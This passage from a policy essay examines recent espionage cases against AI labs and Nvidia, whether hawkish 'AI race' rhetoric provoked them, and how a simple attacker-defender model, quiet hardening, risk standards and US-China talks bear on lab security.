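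The investigation is ongoing. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) reports that prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's computer, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". It also quotes his lawyer, who said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing such secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. In December the government asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

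Even if evidence of Saudi direction turns up, AI rhetoric need not have played a part. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing private information about users to Saudi representatives (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). That was years before anyone wrote about a race to AGI as a matter of national survival.

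Much less of the evidence in the Nvidia affair is public. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The officials said she had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and was sending information to Beijing. American agencies were already looking into whether she had steered advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' summary, *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026).

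Officials later said that China's main intelligence agency had recruited her, according to *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026). Outsiders can't check either claim, because the intelligence behind them is secret. Nvidia's board began looking into whether the relationship had compromised company secrets, according to *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026).

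China had good reason to want information from Nvidia regardless of what American essayists were writing. Nvidia designs the chips that Chinese developers most want, and Huang had been lobbying Trump to let the company sell more of them to China. Someone close to Huang might have learned what Washington was about to allow.

The firmest official claim of state direction concerns Russia. In November prosecutors charged a Russian citizen, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of a company that fits the description of Palantir. An FBI official said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" him. According to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026), D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the company's office, carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, and knocked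 on employees' doors dressed as a food delivery driver. He also allegedly followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles until she found a police patrol, and received three cash payments of $15,000. Prosecutors have not said in their filings whether he obtained any data.

D'iu told investigators that his handlers said they chose Palantir because it was helping Ukraine fight Russia. The federal prosecutor gave the same motive and called the case a "state-sponsored operation", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* (2026). Palantir's work in the war, rather than predictions about AI, explains why it was targeted.

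Anthropic's warning to investors about applicants with false identities is much vaguer. Constantin reported that the company expected such people to keep targeting it, but it gave no number and did not say who was behind the applications. Some of the applications may come from a foreign intelligence service. But American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names, mostly to earn money for their government, and such workers would apply to any company that pays well.

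### Distillation and commercial demand

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, described distillation as an "attack" used to capture a model's answers and try to learn how it reasons. "Attack" is a security term, but to the lab, distillation often looks like a customer breaking the terms of use on a very large scale.

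The agencies attributed the distillation to companies, which have an ordinary commercial reason to do it. A developer that has fallen behind can use a few thousand accounts to collect a better model's answers, which are excellent training material. It would want them even if no American had ever mentioned an AI race. Beijing may encourage the practice, and outsiders often can't tell how closely a Chinese company works with the state. Still, a rise in distillation doesn't show that a Chinese intelligence service has made American labs a higher priority.

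Hawkish policy could also increase distillation even if officials in Beijing learn nothing from American speeches. American labs refuse to serve customers in China, so a Chinese developer that wants their models' outputs has to go through proxies. Export controls on chips also make it more expensive to develop the same abilities independently. There may be good reasons for both policies, but they push Chinese companies towards methods that look covert.

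The timing of distillation attempts could help show what motivates them. If the motive is commercial, attempts should increase when a lab releases a much better model, decrease when someone releases a comparable one for free, and change little after a speech about AI dominance.

### Did spying increase after the speeches?

The cases look different depending on whether one sorts them by when they became public or by when the activity began.

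| Case | Earliest known activity | Became public | Apparent aim | Public evidence of a state role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's thefts from Google | 2022 | March 2024 | Systems for training AI | Economic espionage conviction, but no known orders |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Unknown | None |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff | 2024, by a group known since 2023 | October 2024 | Staff accounts | OpenAI suspects a China-based group |
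| Phishing in an Anthropic employee's name | By September 2026 | October 2026 | Policy researchers' cloud accounts | Proofpoint sees links to China |
| Listening device at OpenAI | September 2026 | October 2026 | Private conversations | Disputed ties to Saudi Arabia |
| Nvidia affair | By October 2026 | October 2026 | Information from the chief executive | Unnamed officials blame Chinese intelligence |
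| Stalking of Palantir staff | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Employees and their data | The FBI says Russia directed and paid for it |
| False applicants at Anthropic | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Jobs at the lab | None |

Three of these cases became public in 2024, none in 2025 and five in the autumn of 2026. The main American securitizing moves came between June and November 2024, so someone counting headlines would conclude that spying rose afterwards.

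The dates of the activity itself give much weaker support. Ding's thefts and the OpenAI intrusion came before all four moves, and the 2024 phishing may have too. For most of the later cases, outsiders know only when the activity came to light, and it could have begun months or years earlier.

Cases also take a long time to surface. Nearly two years passed between Ding's first payment from the Chinese company and his arrest, and the OpenAI intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year. If a foreign service had read the 2024 essays and started an operation soon afterwards, it might well have surfaced in 2025 or 2026. The autumn cases are consistent with that, and so is the quiet year before them, which the service could have spent recruiting.

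Officials were already describing AI as a race before Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. When prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said he had been working for Chinese companies "seeking an edge in the AI technology race", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Because the rhetoric has no clear starting date, comparing spying before and after June 2024 means comparing a period with some hawkish rhetoric to one with more.

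The five autumn reports also have little in common. They involve China, Russia, possibly Saudi Arabia, and applicants whose backers nobody has named. The motives investigators have offered are help for Ukraine, an AI project in Riyadh, and a man's own business prospects. No investigator has mentioned an American speech or essay, but court papers rarely cover how an intelligence service ranks its targets, so this omission proves little.

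### Other reasons for more known cases

Several other changes over the same period could each have produced more cases. Models became much more useful, and Lohn's account of China's motives rests on that change. The companies also grew, and a lab with thousands of employees, several offices and hundreds of suppliers gives a foreign service more people to approach than a lab with a few hundred staff. Attempts could therefore have increased even if no service changed its priorities.

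Better detection and more openness can raise the number of known cases even if the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign services make 40 attempts on AI companies in 2023 and again in 2026. If the companies notice 10% of the attempts in 2023 and a quarter of those become public, the public hears of one case. If they notice 20% in 2026 and half of those become public, it hears of four. OpenAI's conduct did change in this direction. It told no law enforcement agency about the 2023 intrusion, but in 2026 it used its own models to trace the listening device to an employee, called in the FBI and confirmed the discovery publicly.

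Anthropic's disclosure shows that the public record can grow because a company's legal obligations change. If people with false identities had applied to Anthropic in 2023, before it had to warn investors about such risks, the company would have had little reason to tell anyone.

Companies still have reasons not to report espionage. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*. A company that gets little in return for reporting an incident may not report the next one.

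Hawkish framing probably helped improve detection and disclosure, which makes the record even harder to interpret. If a lab hires former intelligence officers because its leaders now believe in a Chinese threat, those officers will find spies that nobody was looking for before. The mobilization effect would then increase the number of known cases, and critics could mistake that increase for evidence of the signalling effect.

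Officials have also gained reasons to publicize cases. Fortune (2024) reported that Attorney General Merrick Garland personally announced the charges against Ding at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco. Clayton went further in October 2026, when the charges against Alfozan became public. He said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" and praised Trump for creating the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. His statement was itself a securitizing move. Six weeks later, Tse said the government didn't have a spy story.

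Officials can also have reasons to stay silent. Intelligence agencies briefed Trump on the Nvidia affair, and he chose not to act. He was reportedly wary of disrupting the company's chip sales and complicating trade with China. The public learned of the affair from journalists. An administration that wants a trade deal with Beijing may hide Chinese cases that it would announce during a trade war, so the number of publicly known Chinese cases partly depends on relations between the two governments.

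### Evidence that could separate the causes

A foreign intelligence service's own list of requirements would be the best evidence. If someone leaked a series of dated Chinese lists, researchers could see when AI labs first appeared, when their rank changed and what the service wanted from them. A rise in rank right after a hawkish speech would suggest that the speech contributed, and a note in the file citing the speech would be close to proof. If the rank rose after the release of a powerful model instead, the model would be the likelier cause. Western governments obtained Soviet lists during the Cold War, so such evidence can exist, but it may take decades to become public.

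Without the lists, analysts have to use an intelligence service's targets to infer what it wants. In October 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it said showed signs of serving "PRC intelligence requirements" (OpenAI, 2025). It based this judgment partly on the users' Chinese and their interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. This method can show roughly what a service wants but not why, because hackers could target the same lab in response to either a speech or a new model.

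The kind of information hackers look for may be better evidence of what is driving the spying. If the cause is speeches about dominance, intelligence services would probably put more effort into learning American plans and intentions, as the hackers in the Proofpoint case apparently did. If the cause is the models' usefulness, they would probably concentrate on weights, training methods and unfixed software flaws. Investigators could begin to distinguish between these causes by recovering the search terms that hackers used inside a lab's network.

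A defector who had attended the meetings where an intelligence service set its priorities could explain the reasoning directly. But defectors want to seem valuable to their hosts, and an American official who already believes that the rhetoric is harmful, or harmless, may ask leading questions. People also tend to remember events in ways that make a better story, so an account in which one famous essay changed Beijing's mind would need support from documents or a second witness.

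Researchers could also compare labs with equally good models but different political profiles. Suppose one chief executive often talks about beating China and another avoids the subject, and a security company that protects both labs counts 50 serious attacks a year on each. After the first executive publishes a widely read essay, the count rises to 150 at the outspoken lab and 100 at the quiet one. Better models and general growth could explain a rise of 50 at each lab, and the outspoken lab's politics might explain its additional 50.

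Even that result would need careful interpretation, because an outspoken lab may also win more military contracts, which themselves attract spies. A bigger weakness is that the comparison would miss any effect shared by both labs. If an essay convinced Beijing that AI will decide the balance of power, every leading lab would become a more attractive target, including those whose leaders never mention China, and attacks on both labs would rise together. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether attacks across the whole industry rise in the weeks after major speeches that don't coincide with a new model. Security companies and email providers probably have much of the data already. The test would work best for phishing and for contractors who choose their own targets, since they can react within days. An agent whom an intelligence service places in a lab may not appear in any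 count for years.

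## Whether the framing protects or endangers labs on balance

Incident counts cannot establish whether hawkish framing has made AI labs safer, because nobody can know how much spying there would have been without it. A simple model can at least show what would have to be true for the hawks or their critics to be right. The model, which economists use to study contests such as lobbying, assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The numbers below are invented.

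Let A stand for the attacker's effort and D for the defender's. The chance that a theft succeeds in a given year is:

p = A / (A + D)

If the attacker and defender make equal efforts, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the attacker makes three times the defender's effort, the chance of theft is 75%. Doubling both efforts leaves that chance unchanged, because only their ratio matters. Hawkish framing therefore lowers the chance of theft only if it raises the defender's effort by a larger proportion than the attacker's. If a government announces a 50% increase in lab security and a rival responds by doubling its effort to steal, the labs are less safe than before.

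### Safer in the end, robbed on the way

The framing may increase the threat to labs faster than it improves their defences, because an intelligence service can move a team of hackers to a new target within weeks, but secure data centres take years to build. Suppose attack (A) and defence (D) would both stay at 1 for three years without the framing. With it, A doubles at once, while D rises slowly.

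| Year | Chance of theft without framing | A with framing | D with framing | Chance of theft with framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| At least one theft in three years | 87.5% | | | 88.75% |

The lab's chance of getting through all three years without a theft is the product of its chances for each year. Without the framing that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and with it 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 11.25%. The framing leaves the lab better protected in the third year but slightly more likely to have been robbed by the end of that year. If both sides keep up the same effort for a fourth year, the chance of a theft over all four years is lower with the framing, at 93.25% compared with 93.75% without it.

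Such small differences are no argument for either side. Modest changes to the assumptions move the result much further, and in both directions.

| Change to the example | Three-year chance without framing | Three-year chance with framing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 88.75% |
| The rival was already making an effort of 2 | 96.3% | 88.75% |
| The new defences arrive a year sooner | 87.5% | 82% |
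| The new defences arrive a year later | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| The rival takes a year to react | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| One lasting weakness decides every attempt | 50% | 62.5% |

If the rival was already spying at full effort, the framing helps the labs. The labs fare exactly the same after the speeches as in the original example, and only the assumption about what would have happened without them has changed. Two people can therefore agree on every known spying case and still disagree about the effect of the rhetoric.

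The original example may be unfair to hawks because the attacker in it reacts immediately. An attacker could plausibly start phishing that quickly, but an intelligence service may need years to recruit an insider.

It may also favour them too much, because it treats each year's risk as independent of the others. In practice, the same weakness can decide many attempts. Staff who are bad at spotting impostors, for example, are probably bad at it every year. In the extreme case, a lab that can survive its most dangerous year will survive the others too, so its three-year risk equals its risk in the worst year. Later improvements then can't make up for the risk the framing adds in the first year. Something similar happens if a hacker who gets in early leaves a way back that later defences don't close. On the other hand, a lab that catches an early intruder will probably improve its security faster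 than it would in response to any speech.

Adding up the chances also treats every theft as equally bad. Suppose instead that models improve so fast that each year's weights are worth twice the previous year's and a stolen copy is worthless within a year. If the three models are worth 1, 2 and 4 units, the expected loss is 3.5 units without the framing and about 3.2 with it. The framing now helps because it lowers the risk to a strong later model, even though it raises the risk to a weak early one.

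The same speech could help to protect a lab's weights but expose its training methods, because a method is worth more to a rival the earlier it is stolen. A rival that steals a method in the first year can use it for three years, but one that steals it in the third year can use it for only one. If the value of a theft is 3, 2 and 1 units in successive years, the expected loss is 3 units without the framing and about 3.3 with it.

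In the formula, risk changes gradually with China's effort and the lab's spending, but real security is more like a series of steps, as in RAND's security levels. A lab with very weak security may lose its weights to an ordinary operation whether or not China doubles its effort, and extra spending may achieve little if it doesn't bring the lab up to the next level.

### What hawks and critics disagree about

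Whether the framing protects or endangers labs on balance depends largely on three quantities: how strongly the rival already believed in AI's importance, how quickly defences improve, and how long stolen material stays valuable. People on both sides often argue about the speakers' sincerity or patriotism, but neither is one of these quantities.

With the defences in the original example, the framing lowers the three-year risk as long as it raises the rival's effort by less than about 86%. In the earlier Bayesian example, an announcement raised the expected value of a theft by about three-quarters for an unconvinced rival and by less than a tenth for a convinced one. If effort rose in the same proportions, the framing would reduce the risk from an unconvinced rival a little and the risk from a convinced one a lot.

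Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. China is not yet convinced, they argue, but may feel compelled to join in if the story takes hold. They think the resulting race would bring three dangers: the United States could lose, the rivalry could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the technology.

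Their account of China's present behaviour agrees with what Toner, Chan and Lohn have said. Their prediction about its future behaviour has less support. The only work they cite for it is Werner's 2024 article, which gave no evidence that American rhetoric had changed any Chinese official's mind. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, so it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Chinese analysts will have noticed this, which gives them a reason to discount the rhetoric.

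Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI have probably changed since 2024. In September 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi may have agreed only to humour his host. But by then he had heard the American view directly from the president, and his officials had seen two more years of new models. They would have learned much less from another essay about the decisive importance of AI than from one published in June 2024.

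The hawks' case is weaker on whether the framing has sped up defence. More than two years after *Situational Awareness*, Congress has set no security rules for the largest developers, and labs are still working towards the level of protection that might stop a top-priority operation. The companies have done more than the government, but they took many of their measures for ordinary business reasons.

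Race rhetoric could even weaken security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some safety groups use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety and security thresholds. It mainly focuses on unreliable models in military systems and critical infrastructure, which an adversary could exploit. But a lab that believes it can't spare a month may skip a security review for the same reason. If the framing doubled A and also cut D from 1 to 0.8, the chance of theft in a single year would rise from 50% to 71%.

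Fast progress helps the hawks' case most by shortening the useful life of stolen material. Weights that a thief copied in 2024 would be of little commercial use by the end of 2026, so a dangerous period soon after the speeches may have done less harm than critics feared. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears. Fast progress also leaves less time to build defences before the next valuable model is ready to steal.

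A reasonable guess is that the framing of 2024 left the labs somewhat more exposed at first, because protection came slowly, but that the increase was small, because China had treated AI as a national priority since 2017. Whether the framing helps the labs in the long run depends on the completion of defences that are still unfinished, for which the hawks could fairly claim some credit. Without those defences, the framing will have brought the labs publicity but not protection.

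### Hardening without an announcement

A lab or government can also try to improve security without saying publicly why. Suppose a quiet programme raises D to only 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 over the three years, and the rival doesn't notice.

| Rival | No action | Quiet programme | Hawkish framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would double its effort after the speeches | 87.5% | 82.2% | 88.75% |
| Was already at full effort | 96.3% | 94% | 88.75% |

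The quiet programme does better against the rival that reacts to speeches, even though it adds only a quarter as much defence as the larger programme by the third year. If the rival is already at full effort, keeping quiet gains nothing and the larger programme does better.

But quiet requests are often ignored. Managers at OpenAI, for example, reportedly left serious flaws unfixed for months after staff raised them. A lab whose managers ignore such requests belongs in the "no action" column. A lab also can't quietly buy government help, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes it may need to stop a determined state.

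Congress can fund programmes in secret, as it does for intelligence through classified parts of its budget bills. The US-China commission put its own AI priority in a classified annex in 2025. Members still need a reason to vote for the money, but they can hear it in a closed session. However, voters can't judge a programme they don't know about. Secrecy can also fail suddenly, as it did when reporters learned of the NSA's request about cryptography.

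### Standards written for criminals

Another approach is to require strong security because criminals or terrorists might steal a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues thought labs should put guarding against such thieves ahead of guarding against a rival superpower. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that if Washington forced labs to protect their weights from China, the rule would also keep dangerous models away from terrorists and slow the models' spread. Since the same protections work against both, officials could defend much of the same rule without mentioning China.

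This reasoning has some diplomatic appeal because neither government wants a criminal gang to have a model that can break into power stations. ClawdBytes (2026), a news digest, reported that the May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a protocol to keep frontier models from non-state actors, though other accounts mention only an agreement to hold talks. Beijing also learns less about American ambitions from a standard meant to keep models from such groups, although the standard still confirms that the models are powerful.

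Companies might comply more readily with government requirements than with voluntary advice. Forethought suggested that if the government set very high standards and left companies to meet them, the money at stake in AI would give companies a strong incentive to do so.

But a standard designed to stop criminals may not protect against states. American nuclear power plants must be able to fight off a group of armed attackers, but federal rules do not require their owners to defend them against an enemy state, which is the government's job. An AI lab that met a similar standard could keep out a ransomware gang and still lose its weights to an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars. If regulators demanded more, such as keeping weights on an isolated network, companies would ask which criminals justified the expense, and regulators could not answer honestly without mentioning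 states.

### Risk without a named enemy

Risk framing avoids that problem by focusing on how much danger is acceptable, whoever causes it. Nuclear engineers did this during an actual arms race. Chauncey Starr worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, he proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no higher than about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He also thought experts should measure risks but a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept.

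Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer this kind of risk framing for AI, and hope that governments will eventually handle most AI issues through ordinary politics. They note that Biden's 2023 order required developers of large models to report on their training and tests, much as drug companies and aircraft makers report to regulators without anyone declaring an emergency. They acknowledge that risk framing can also spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity and encourage people to monitor themselves.

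Framing AI as a risk can lead to serious protection for labs, as it did with Biden's counterintelligence orders. But Trump rescinded those orders, and because he calls the danger to humanity a "hoax", he is unlikely to fund security on that basis.

Starr's method has a deeper problem when applied to espionage. An intelligence service can respond to better locks by sending more people, whereas better pumps don't make a reactor more likely to fail. Suppose a regulator set the acceptable chance of theft at 1% a year. In the contest model, D would have to be 99 times A, and the rival could push the risk above the limit at any time by raising A. To set a sensible standard, the regulator would need intelligence on who the likely attackers are and how badly they want the weights, and China will often be among them. The regulator could keep that assessment classified and publish only the requirements,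 which would at least avoid turning a technical rule into a public statement about dominance.

### Talking to Beijing

Diplomacy tries to lower A directly, while the other methods try to raise D without raising A. Talks could make American plans look less threatening and give Beijing a legal way to learn some of what it would otherwise learn by spying, though they can't make a lab's weights less valuable.

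The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue that promised to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

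Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But he still spoke in terms of competition in the same interview, saying American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

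Analysts who support the talks mostly want them to stay narrow. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, but not negotiating over export controls or access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment similarly rejects any deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Holding the dialogue inside trade consultations makes such a deal easier to propose.

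Rendall and colleagues want the two countries to go further and do safety research together. They argue that even without such an agreement, the United States should share what it learns about keeping advanced AI under control, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, Washington told Moscow about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing would also signal that the United States wants to avoid a race, and rivals would not need to steal the research it shared.

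AI safety research is harder to share than the locks on a warhead, because some of it also makes models more useful, whereas locks don't make a bomb more powerful. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots commercially successful. Labs would therefore have to choose carefully what to share, and their most valuable secrets would still be worth stealing.

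Hawks object more bluntly that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted before a Trump-Xi summit. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* called for a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls. The history of Chinese spying partly supports his view. Chinese commercial hacking appears to have fallen after the 2015 agreement on trade secrets but later rose again, and some analysts doubt that Beijing ever complied. A promise not to steal from AI labs would be at least as hard to verify, because a victim may never notice the theft or may be unable to prove who was responsible. Even good-faith talks carry some risk, since a delegation that discusses how it tests models will reveal something about them.

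The two governments have not yet made such a promise. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists Chinese hacking among the issues the May meeting left unresolved, and notes that Trump's comments afterwards seemed to equate it with what the United States does. In November, while the Nvidia affair was still in the news, Bessent told CNBC that the spying allegations had not come up in Trump's meeting with Xi.
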